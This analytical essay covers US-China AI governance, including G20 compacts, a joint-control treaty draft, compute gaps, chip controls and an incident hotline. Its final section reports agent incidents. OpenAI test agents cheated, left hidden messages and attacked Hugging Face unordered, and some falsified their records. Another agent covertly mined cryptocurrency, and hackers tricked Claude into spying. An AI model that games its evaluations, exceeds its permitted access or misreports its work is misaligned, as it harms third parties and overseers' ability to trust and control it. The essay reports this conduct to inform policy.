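The G20 has moved further from limits. In September 2026 all its members, including China, backed American-led principles on AI. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) describes the principles as favouring existing regulators and rules aimed at demonstrated rather than hypothetical harms. Nobody can demonstrate the harm of a superintelligence before one exists, so a government that applied the principles strictly could not agree to a ban in advance. The G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), dated 2 September, opens with AI's promise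 for industry and growth.

Andy Burnham now wants another compact from the same group. The British prime minister told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes a letter he had received from the AI Security Institute, which found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* calls the proposed deal the Manchester Compact, after the city where G20 leaders will meet on 27 and 28 November 2027, and gives its four principles:

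- People keep control of AI systems and can step in when something goes wrong.
- Developers disclose risks and report incidents.
- Independent experts assess how well companies manage those risks.
- The public benefits, for example through science and medicine.

The second and third of Burnham's four principles could become real duties, but none of the four, as he has described them, sets a level of capability or risk at which a developer would have to stop. According to Politico's account of the planning, relayed by the Greek news site enikos.gr, G20 members would first agree on technical standards that AI companies could largely supervise themselves. A formal agreement on regulation might follow, but the United States, China or both would probably resist it. One MP from Burnham's party said that Beijing and Washington had no idea what Britain wanted from the G20.

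The timetable is another problem. Burnham said that November 2027 would be too late to agree on safeguards, but a former British G20 negotiator expects only something very general at the Miami summit this December, with detailed talks to follow in 2027. Britain will seek an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting avoids rules that might clash with the compact, but it means Burnham will be asking other governments to accept duties that Britain has not yet put into law.

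### Two governments and everyone else

Suppose a team in Brazil wanted to train a medium-sized general-purpose model on sixteen H100 chips for ten days. Under the draft agreement, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the training in writing, and Brazil's government would have no vote on the rules they applied. Scher and colleagues compare the Executive Council to the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but that board has 35 members, none of whom has a veto.

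Supporters of the Council reply that it reflects where the power already lies, and that a small body can adjust the limits quickly as the technology changes. They add that it could admit more members and invite others to its debates. Speed is a good reason to let a few people tighten a limit in an emergency, but a weaker reason to let two governments alone write the initial rules or decide when to lift them, since those decisions would take months or years anyway. Other governments would probably also be more willing to report a hidden data centre if they had helped to write the rules.

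The second complaint is that a joint arrangement would give governments too much power. Under the draft, governments would monitor where AI researchers work, interview them and punish forbidden research. Scher and colleagues admit that rulers could abuse these powers, but think the present course is worse, because a superintelligence that obeyed its makers might leave one to ten people in control of it. That comparison is persuasive for readers who believe superintelligence is close, but those who doubt it would be accepting new surveillance to prevent something that might never happen.

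Each power's veto would protect it from the other, but would not protect citizens from their own government. The draft tries to address this by forbidding retaliation against whistleblowers and requiring members to offer them asylum, but an engineer who exposed a secret Chinese or American project would still have to get out of the country before asylum could help.

Plan A would extend joint control beyond AI laboratories. If the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent, the ratio of the American economy to China's would grow about ninefold in ten years, enough to start a new arms race. To prevent this, the two governments would confine the fastest growth to special zones that all sides monitored. Around 2040 they would give AI systems the final say over some decisions, including the launch of nuclear weapons. Human leaders would still make policy, but an AI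 could refuse an order to launch. Supporters of the plan see this as a safeguard against coups and madness, but it would overturn Biden and Xi's 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons.

Power could also become concentrated if a government convinced that superintelligence was near took over the AI companies, a possibility raised in a reader's comment below the AI Futures Project's announcement. The reader doubts that such a government could have a deal with China while leaving the technology in private hands. Plan A spreads control more widely by keeping the companies in business, but only as long as both governments choose to let them operate.

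### What middle powers could contribute or block

The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, according to the UN panel. Other countries cannot match their spending either. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* puts private American investment in AI at nearly $286 billion in 2025 and projects that five US companies will spend more than $700 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026.

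Countries other than the United States and China still pose a risk. If they all pooled their supercomputers, they would have between a seventh and an eighth of American capacity. If the computation needed for a given result falls by two thirds each year, they could achieve what today's American capacity allows in less than two years. That is close to the "couple of years" that Scher and colleagues expect a pause by the two powers alone to last. In practice, though, few other countries would pool their supercomputers.

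The Non-Proliferation Treaty is an imperfect precedent for keeping such countries in an agreement. It has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside it, and North Korea left and did the same. The world has survived these exceptions, but Scher and colleagues think even one superintelligence would be too many. The incentives they propose might persuade most states to join, because a country outside the agreement would struggle to buy chips. Their last resort, disrupting a country's project, is much less convincing against a nuclear power such as India or Russia, because it would carry the same risk of war as under MAIM. A country could also undermine the agreement without building anything large, by letting researchers publish more efficient training methods.

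A few smaller economies could block the arrangement at its first step. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC produces about 90 per cent of advanced logic chips. Two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. Astral Codex Ten describes the places outside the United States and China with such companies as client states on "very short leashes", and treats a role for other countries as nice but unnecessary. But joint control of new chips could not work if the Dutch government refused to let Chinese inspectors into ASML, or demanded a seat on the Council in return.

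Taiwan is an even harder case. Beijing claims the island and would object to treating it as a state. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but international inspectors visit its nuclear sites through an agreement with the United States, and the draft agreement suggests copying this arrangement. But nuclear inspectors only look for forbidden uses, whereas joint control of chips would give Beijing a say in who may buy the island's most important export. Taiwan's government would have good reason to resist that, and Washington might well support Taiwan.

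Many of these countries have already moved closer to Washington. Pax Silica, an American-led group founded in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips and minerals, had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026, including Germany, the Netherlands and the European Union. Some participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise fear that this group and China's new organisation will deepen the division into two camps. A joint arrangement would have to open the American camp's factories to Chinese inspectors, but its members joined for almost the opposite purpose.

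Middle powers can also help by supplying expertise that both sides might trust. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that other governments wanted to learn from the AI Security Institute's methods after it tested Claude Mythos in April 2026, and that Britain planned to work with France, Germany and Canada. Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026) reports that Burnham has since presented Britain as an honest broker. Britain is a close American ally, so Beijing may not accept it as neutral. China might more readily accept a team that included testers from Brazil or Singapore, but that team would first need the skills the British institute has spent several years building.

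## Whether the two countries are in the same race, and how close they are

Beijing would give up little by accepting a ceiling on AI training if it mainly wants AI in factories, hospitals and government offices, but a great deal if it wants to build superintelligence first. The size of the sacrifice also depends on how far behind Chinese developers are. People who disagree about a deal with China often disagree about either Beijing's aims or the size of that gap.

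### What Beijing wants from AI

China's official targets are mostly for adoption, and can be met with models that a rival surpassed a year ago. In August 2025 the State Council published its "AI Plus" initiative, with targets of more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. That October, the Communist Party called for carrying out the initiative in full in its proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan.

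In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, Ó hÉigeartaigh contrasts China's focus on long-term development with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Transformer's account of how technology companies promoted the story of a race draws on a paper he co-wrote, so it does not independently confirm his view. Lobbyists' motives are also weak evidence of Beijing's, since a claim that suits a company may still be true.

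Chinese companies, however, sound much more like American ones than Chinese ministries do. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's goal was AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further and called artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. Ó hÉigeartaigh's contrast is therefore partly between a government and private companies. But Chinese companies still need the government's permission to import chips, so its priorities limit what they can attempt.

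In *Promethean Rivalry*, Drexel argues that competition for AI dominance is already under way and that the United States must widen its lead. But the contest he describes covers warfare, surveillance, genetics and the management of catastrophic risks, and he treats superintelligence as theoretical. He also suggests that spreading American AI faster than China spreads its own might do more for safety than limited agreements with Beijing. He and Ó hÉigeartaigh can both be right, because the two countries can be in a race for stronger armed forces and a larger share of the world's AI customers without both racing towards superintelligence.

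### The chips that Beijing turned away

A government that expected superintelligence within a year or two would want every advanced chip it could get. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, then its second most powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers. Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than two million for 2026, about three times what Nvidia could supply, before Beijing asked them to pause, according to Asianet Newsable's *China Reportedly Asks Domestic Companies To Pause On Nvidia H200 Chip Orders* (2026). Reuters' *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reports that by May Washington had approved about ten buyers, each for up to 75,000 chips, but Nvidia had delivered none.

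Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed H200-generation chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each. But about 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping H200s to China, without giving a reason. Three days later Bessent told CNBC that there had been a "paucity" of orders because China was developing its own chips, Mint reports. His explanation fits the Chinese government's position better than that of the companies, which wanted far more chips than they got.

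By a rough estimate, the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong that Beijing gave up could repeat the training of Grok 4, one of the largest known training runs, in under ten days if a developer could run them as one machine. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists a speculative estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for training Grok 4, a model from the American company xAI. The ten-day figure also relies on an assumption by Scher and colleagues that sixteen H100 chips, which match the H200 in raw computing power, can perform about 10^22 FLOP in a week.

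This is good evidence against the idea that China is sprinting to superintelligence, but weaker evidence against a longer race. Beijing wants to protect its own chipmakers. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that officials also worried about hidden vulnerabilities, because the chips must pass through US territory on their way to China. A government planning for the 2030s might reasonably accept less computing power now in return for a supply that Washington could not cut off or tamper with.

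### How many months behind

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own set of tests, some of them secret. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking. More recent measurements cover two models from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI (2026) tested GLM-5.2, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a result for its successor, GLM-5.3.

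| Measured by | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023, general ability | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026, general ability | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026, general ability | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months in general ability, 4 in hacking |
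| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Open-weight models are an imperfect stand-in for Chinese ones. The leading open-weight models in these tests are Chinese, but some Chinese companies keep their best models closed, and some American companies publish theirs.

Estimates vary partly because analysts define the lag differently. Suppose the leader scores 100 in January and 110 in July, and the follower scores 105 in October. The follower's lag is nine months if measured from the January model, which it has beaten, and three months if measured from the July model, which is still better. It is six months if measured from a straight line between the two, which reaches 105 in April. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit such lines because companies release models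 at irregular intervals.

Epoch AI's data can suggest that open models lag closed ones by four, six or eight months, depending on the measure. The four-month figure is generous to open models. Epoch's researchers repeatedly resample the benchmark results at random, and count an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples. If they require the open model's estimated score to be higher, the lag grows to six months. They also put the average difference in score at 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released some eight months apart.

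The choice of tests matters at least as much. DeepSeek's own results showed V4 Pro matching American models about two months old, while CAISI's showed it matching GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On problems from a 2024 university mathematics contest, V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 per cent. On a secret CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent and V4 Pro 44 per cent. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not. The LessWrong post *how far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

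CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, which makes its figure more credible than DeepSeek's. But it used only nine benchmarks for V4 Pro, and the AI newsletter Interconnects objects that a few of them heavily affect the total. Interconnects also points out that CAISI and Epoch AI both test coding with a simple standard setup, although companies train their models to work inside more elaborate coding tools. Neither measure shows how much work a Chinese AI agent would do for a paying customer.

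AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results. Even within hacking, the gap depends on the task. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short exercises, but nearly seven on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it comes from fewer tests. A model with the necessary hacking skill may also stall in such an attack because it cannot plan over many steps.

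Moonshot's Kimi K3 is further behind American models in hacking than an overall figure would suggest. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, when AISI and CAISI tested it on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser, the leading American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none. American officials allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on the outputs of an American model. The Decoder suggests that this could explain why it is strong in general but weak at hacking, since American companies block dangerous answers and few would end up in the training data. If so, Chinese models may be close behind in ordinary skills but further behind in dangerous ones. But AISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 doesn't fit that pattern well, and nobody has shown how Moonshot trained its model.

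A lag in months is also a poor measure of the difference in ability at a given moment. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) finds that GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching an American model released 3.4 months earlier. By then, the best American model had already reached 60. The same lag means a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. In hacking, a six-month lead means a factor of 2.4 in task length at the 4.7-month doubling time, but would mean a factor of only 1.7 if the doubling time were eight months.

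A country can develop dangerous AI well before it catches up with the leader. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the Chinese lab Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Epoch AI later found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

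### The gap in computing power

China is much further behind in hardware. The United States leads by five to one in the UN panel's figures for the largest AI supercomputers. The real gap could be larger or smaller, because Chinese companies rent chips in other countries and the figures leave out smaller machines.

The computation used in single training runs may differ even more. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, and gives a speculative figure of 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, released the previous August. Kimi K2.5 scored almost as well on Epoch AI's index with about one eleventh of the computation. If the computation needed for a given result falls by two thirds each year, Kimi K2.5's later release explains a factor of only 1.7. The remaining factor of nearly seven could come from better training methods, copying, tuning to public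 tests or errors in the estimates.

So five times the computing power has not given American companies a lead of years. That advantage may matter more if AI takes over AI research, because computing power would then determine how many artificial researchers a country can run. With equally good models and equally efficient chips, the United States could run five for every one in China. Epoch AI's index measures the gap in months between models released so far, and could be a poor guide to the gap if AI takes over the research.

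### Whether chip controls hold a lead

Chinese companies barred from buying the best American chips could still rent them abroad. The Commerce Department's rule of 16 November 2026 is meant to prevent this. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the centre will give companies from China and certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Exporters also need licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for some American companies.

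The limit is low enough to affect the largest models but not all Chinese training. At the rate Scher and colleagues assume, 750 chips could repeat Kimi K2.5's training in about twelve weeks but would need about 20 years to repeat Grok 4's. The rule also exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies expect the rule to cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Direct sales of licensed chips to China were running at just under $10 billion a year before they stopped. If the forecast is roughly right, Chinese companies were getting far more computing power from abroad than from the H200s that Beijing let in. Nvidia expects other customers to buy the chips.

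The rule may not last in its present form. The Commerce Department used to advise that its export rules didn't cover renting out computing capacity, and it had supported a bill to extend its powers, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Officials will review licence applications case by case, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so the administration could also grant licences freely. The rule also removes the Biden administration's restrictions on exporting the weights of advanced models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), though the government had never enforced the wider rule that contained them.

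Critics think such controls will make the United States lose its lead. Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that in January 2025 Nvidia called the Biden administration's rule misguided and warned that it risked "squandering America's hard-won technological advantage". Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, said that the company had about 95 per cent of China's advanced chip market before controls tightened, and that they had effectively reduced its share of the country's AI chip market to zero. Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers gained customers who could no longer buy American chips, which gave them money to improve their own.

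The H200 episode weakens this argument. When Washington reopened the market, Beijing itself protected Huawei by keeping most of the chips out. More American sales would not have stopped the Chinese government from wanting self-reliance, although earlier export controls probably strengthened that desire.

A protected market also doesn't guarantee enough chips. Sen notes in *China's Nvidia H200 Bottleneck Deepens* that US restrictions on advanced memory and chipmaking machines limit what Chinese factories can produce. By late October, a server with eight H200s reportedly sold in China for about $900,000, roughly three times the price a year earlier. According to The Standard's *Nvidia China clients to get 1pc of ordered RTX chips*, Chinese companies have also ordered about six million of a weaker Nvidia chip that US rules allow, worth some $70 billion. These orders suggest that Chinese chips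 don't meet their needs.

Both sides of the dispute may be right, but over different periods. Export controls appear to be limiting China's computing power now while giving Chinese chipmakers a reason to increase the supply later. The current shortage matters more if superintelligence is three years away, but if it is fifteen years away, the United States may have used up its advantage by then.

### What the gap does to a deal

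A country close behind the leader may refuse limits because it hopes to catch up, as McGuire argues, while one far behind may want limits that the leader refuses. China is close behind by one measure and far behind by the other. Beijing may think its developers can match American models, while Washington thinks the US will win in the end because of its chips. If so, neither would want to stop.

China's aims affect which limits it might accept. A training ceiling of 10^26 FLOP would be below the estimate for Grok 4 but well above the estimate of about 1.5 × 10^25 for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, so at first it would restrict American companies almost exclusively. A limit on the number of chips would be worse for a government that wants AI agents throughout its economy, because every agent needs chips. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a limit of 10^24 FLOP, less than a fifth of what Kimi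 K2.5 used. Accepting that would be a real sacrifice for China even if Beijing has no interest in superintelligence.

How Beijing handles scarce chips could be evidence of its aims. If it let in the H200s in Hong Kong and gave most of them to one laboratory for a single training run, Ó hÉigeartaigh's reading would look wrong. His reading would look better if Beijing spread the chips among hospitals, manufacturers and cloud companies, or kept refusing them while prices rose. Chinese developers' publishing habits are also evidence, because a country seeking a decisive advantage would probably stop giving away its best models.

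The jump in hacking ability that AISI observed in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, offers a test of how far behind China is. At a lag of four to seven months, a Chinese open-weight model should have matched it between August and November. GLM-5.3, released in August, apparently did not. Epoch AI puts it six to seven months behind, which would make it equal to models from about January or February if the lag is counted from its release. A match by early 2027 would mean that the lag had grown only modestly, while no match by the middle of that year would suggest that computing power, or access to models worth copying, had begun to matter more. The price of computing power in China offers a similar test for the dispute over controls, because if it falls while imports stay blocked, Chinese factories are replacing the missing imports.

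## Whether incidents with AI agents push the two countries together

Accidents with AI agents could bring the United States and China closer if each government learned that its own laboratories can lose control of an agent, and that the other government might mistake such an accident for an attack. American companies disclosed several such accidents in the summer of 2026, and in September the two governments agreed to set up an incident channel. But the governments had started talking about AI risks before these accidents became known.

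### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

On 8 July OpenAI began testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of very hard hacking exercises. The agents were meant to work separately, but some found a way to leave each other messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. The three investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, two safety non-profits.

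No human ordered the attack. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out the answers, but wrongly believed the scoring program would also check their method. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined it anyway.

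OpenAI took more than a week to learn what its agents had done. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. OpenAI's security alarm went off on 19 July, and staff connected the two the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had failed to act on several earlier signs. In late May, one team had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how serious this behaviour was.

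Hugging Face found the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July described an attack run entirely by an autonomous AI system. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company did not know whose system it was and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) discussed the AI tools that state hackers and criminals were starting to develop. OpenAI admitted responsibility the next day, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent.

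Hugging Face, an American company, also depended on a Chinese model to investigate the attack by American AI. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the attack data it needed to analyse. It then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai that it could run on its own computers, The Stack reports.

### Other accidents, in both countries

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April. Australia's government said that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its health data portals, according to VOA. The Australian case is the closest to what a US–China channel is meant to handle, because an agent from one country got into another country's government system. But Australia, as an American ally, had little reason to suspect an attack by Washington.

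Chinese developers have had accidents too. Researchers at Alibaba reported that ROME, an agent they were training, had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency, without being asked to do either. No agent from one country is known to have harmed the other in any of these accidents.

China has made some formal preparations for AI incidents. Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, note in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and that Xi has warned of "technological loss of control". The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main AI regulator, oversees security assessments of models before release. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure in China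 have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within an hour.

These rules mainly protect Chinese networks and users. They do not obviously require a company to report that an agent escaped from a private test and damaged a computer abroad. The rules on human-like AI services that took effect in July 2026 address a different problem, since they cover systems that imitate people in conversation. A 2025 framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI is more relevant because it sets limits for dangers such as loss of control, but it is voluntary.

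### Deliberate attacks and Chinese models

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to spy on about thirty organisations, but it published few technical details that would let outsiders check who was responsible. If Anthropic is right, the campaign gives US officials a reason to doubt that the Chinese government mainly fears accidents.

Bessent went much further in a CNBC interview in November 2026, saying that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models, according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* mentions American concern about reports that attackers had used some Chinese tools, but does not name any tool or attack. Taken literally, Bessent's claim is false, because OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face and the hackers of 2025 used Claude.

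A narrower claim would be reasonable. Criminals can download a Chinese open-weight model and remove its safeguards, and OpenAI expects open models to soon match the abilities its agents showed in July. But a model's country of origin is weak evidence of who is using it or why.

| Case | Who built the model | Who ran it | Who wanted the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spying campaign of 2025 | Anthropic | Hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state | The hackers |
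| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI | No human |
| A criminal with a downloaded Chinese model (hypothetical) | A Chinese company | The criminal, in any country | The criminal |

A government that knows only who built the model could wrongly blame Washington for the spying campaign and Beijing for the criminal's attack.

### An American agent in a Chinese hospital

Suppose a laboratory in California is testing an agent, which gets onto the internet and enters the network of a hospital in Shanghai. The agent is looking for files that might help it pass its test, but it disrupts the systems doctors use to view scans. Suppose also that everyone takes as long to understand what happened as they did in July.

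The hospital's engineers find stolen passwords and an intruder that exploits unknown software flaws. An accident is easiest to mistake for an attack at this point, because a foreign intelligence service could leave the same traces. The intruder's internet address may not reveal who is responsible either. In July, OpenAI's agents gained control of an application at another cloud company, which they could use as a base for later attacks.

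Chinese officials then ask Washington whether the agent is American. The laboratory has not noticed anything, so American officials can honestly reply that they know of no such accident. Nine days after the break-in, they have to admit that the agent was American. Beijing now has reason to think the first answer was a lie, and may not believe the explanation that follows. Washington would do better to say at first only that it is checking and when it will report next.

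**Domestic reporting.** Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need to require AI companies to report serious incidents at home. According to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*, American companies that signed a White House accord in September must appoint an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026. They have also agreed to set up controls meant to stop models from gaining unexpected access to computer systems. These controls might help a company notice an escaped agent, but the incident channel works only if the company also tells its government.

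A strict reporting deadline would have made little difference in July, because OpenAI's alarm went off only after eight of the nine days had passed. A duty to report near misses could have helped much more, because OpenAI's staff saw the first signs in late May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

Analysts differ on which incidents would call for notification. Triolo expects that one trigger would be an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks the governments would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accident that shuts down a hospital. Karson and Koh would count only a single event that endangers people or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response.

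| What happens in the other country | Triolo's threshold | Chan's threshold | Karson and Koh's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent enters a hospital network but does no damage | Notify | Do not notify | Do not notify |
| An agent shuts the hospital down | Notify | Notify | Probably notify |
| Agents attack a company as they attacked Hugging Face | Notify | Probably do not notify | Probably do not notify |

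With a high threshold, the channel might not have been used for the accident that best shows why it is needed. The hospital would also get no warning in time to prevent the damage. A low threshold could produce so many notices that officials stop taking them seriously, and each one would embarrass the sender. The governments could use a low threshold for routine messages between technical staff and a high one for alerts to senior officials. Karson and Koh propose three tiers, drawing on the distinction between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to it.

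A hotline for AI incidents needs technical staff who can understand a message and know which company to call. The existing military phone link between the two countries requires 48 hours' notice, and Beijing did not answer calls on another hotline during the crises of 1999 and 2001. Karson and Koh suggest that the US State Department run the American end with CAISI, which already tests models for the leading American developers. China's Foreign Ministry could run the other end with the Cyberspace Administration. Karson and Koh prefer civilian agencies because political disputes disrupt military channels more easily, and they want regular exchanges so that staff know each other before an emergency.

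The governments have not named the offices that will do this work. As of 17 November, they had also not said publicly what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Bessent and He Lifeng, who lead the AI dialogue, would need help from people who can read a security log. Melanie Sisson of Brookings says both presidents should hear quickly about any incident affecting nuclear command or similarly critical infrastructure, so technical staff would also need authority to alert them at any hour.

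Karson and Koh do not want the channel used to decide who is to blame, and would handle clear state attacks elsewhere. This would make the channel easier to agree on, but in the Shanghai case Beijing most urgently needs to know whether it is under attack. Officials would not know whether the incident belonged in the channel until they had solved it. The channel would therefore have to accept questions about intrusions of unknown origin, even if it left formal accusations to others.

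Washington would then need to show that it had not ordered the break-in. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, writes that it is unclear how either government could do so. The best evidence would be the laboratory's records of what the agent did and how it reasoned. After the attack on Hugging Face, Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, and those agents were often unreliable. OpenAI's agents had also experimented with falsifying their own records, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained some false results, though only on a small scale.

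Chinese investigators are unlikely to get that much access to an American laboratory, and copies of the records might not convince them. Even if the model's reasoning looked harmless, that would not prove the incident was an accident, because its users could have deceived it. In the 2025 spying campaign, according to Anthropic, the hackers told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm.

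The laboratory's next steps could be more convincing. It could stop its agents at once and give the hospital a list of the computers they entered, the passwords they took and the flaws they used. A spy agency would be reluctant to do this, because it would lose its access. A state that had already done the damage it wanted would lose much less by disclosing these details to pass off the attack as an accident. Such evidence is therefore more useful after an intrusion that only steals data than after one that shuts a hospital down.

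**Protection of secrets.** A useful warning can also help the rival. A research model that OpenAI had not planned to release drove most of the attack on Hugging Face. If that model had entered the hospital's systems, a warning from Washington would have revealed to Beijing that it existed and what it could do. A list of software flaws, like a published fix, could help attackers as well as the hospital.

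Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. The governments could limit the first message to what the victim needs to stop the damage, and discuss causes later. That discussion would often have to wait anyway. According to The Decoder, METR expects that a full investigation of an agent's misbehaviour could take weeks or months. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, another IAPS proposal, would add a review by both countries after each incident.

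Karson and Koh want notification to be voluntary, which makes agreement easier but lets a government stay silent when an accident involves its most secret model. A government might also stay silent for political reasons. If an agent from a Chinese laboratory entered a hospital's computer systems in Ohio, Beijing might fear that Bessent would use its warning as proof that Chinese models are dangerous, or that Washington would tighten its chip controls again. A government that wants honest warnings has to treat an accident the other side reports differently from one it discovers itself.

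### Did the accidents lead to the September agreement?

An incident channel was proposed before the accidents happened. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) called for one a few weeks after the Geneva talks. At their May 2026 summit, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. Soon afterward, Karson and Koh recommended a channel covering malfunctions and loss of control. They thought Anthropic's limited release of Mythos, which had worried people in China, had also changed the Trump administration's view of the risk. Fear of what new models could do was therefore already bringing the governments together, without an accident.

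When Bessent announced the American proposal on 20 September, he justified it in general terms, saying that the two leading AI powers should become more transparent, "just like any cross-border activity". The Associated Press report, carried in ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), does not quote him mentioning any accident. Xi was equally general in November, when he called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

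The content of the talks did change, however. In May, Bessent wanted a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. By November, Report quotes him describing a channel for each country to warn the other of serious incidents involving its own models. The protocol he wanted in May would not have covered what happened in July, because OpenAI was running the models itself. The accidents may well have caused this change, but officials could also have taken the idea from proposals such as Karson and Koh's, and neither government has published a record of the negotiations.

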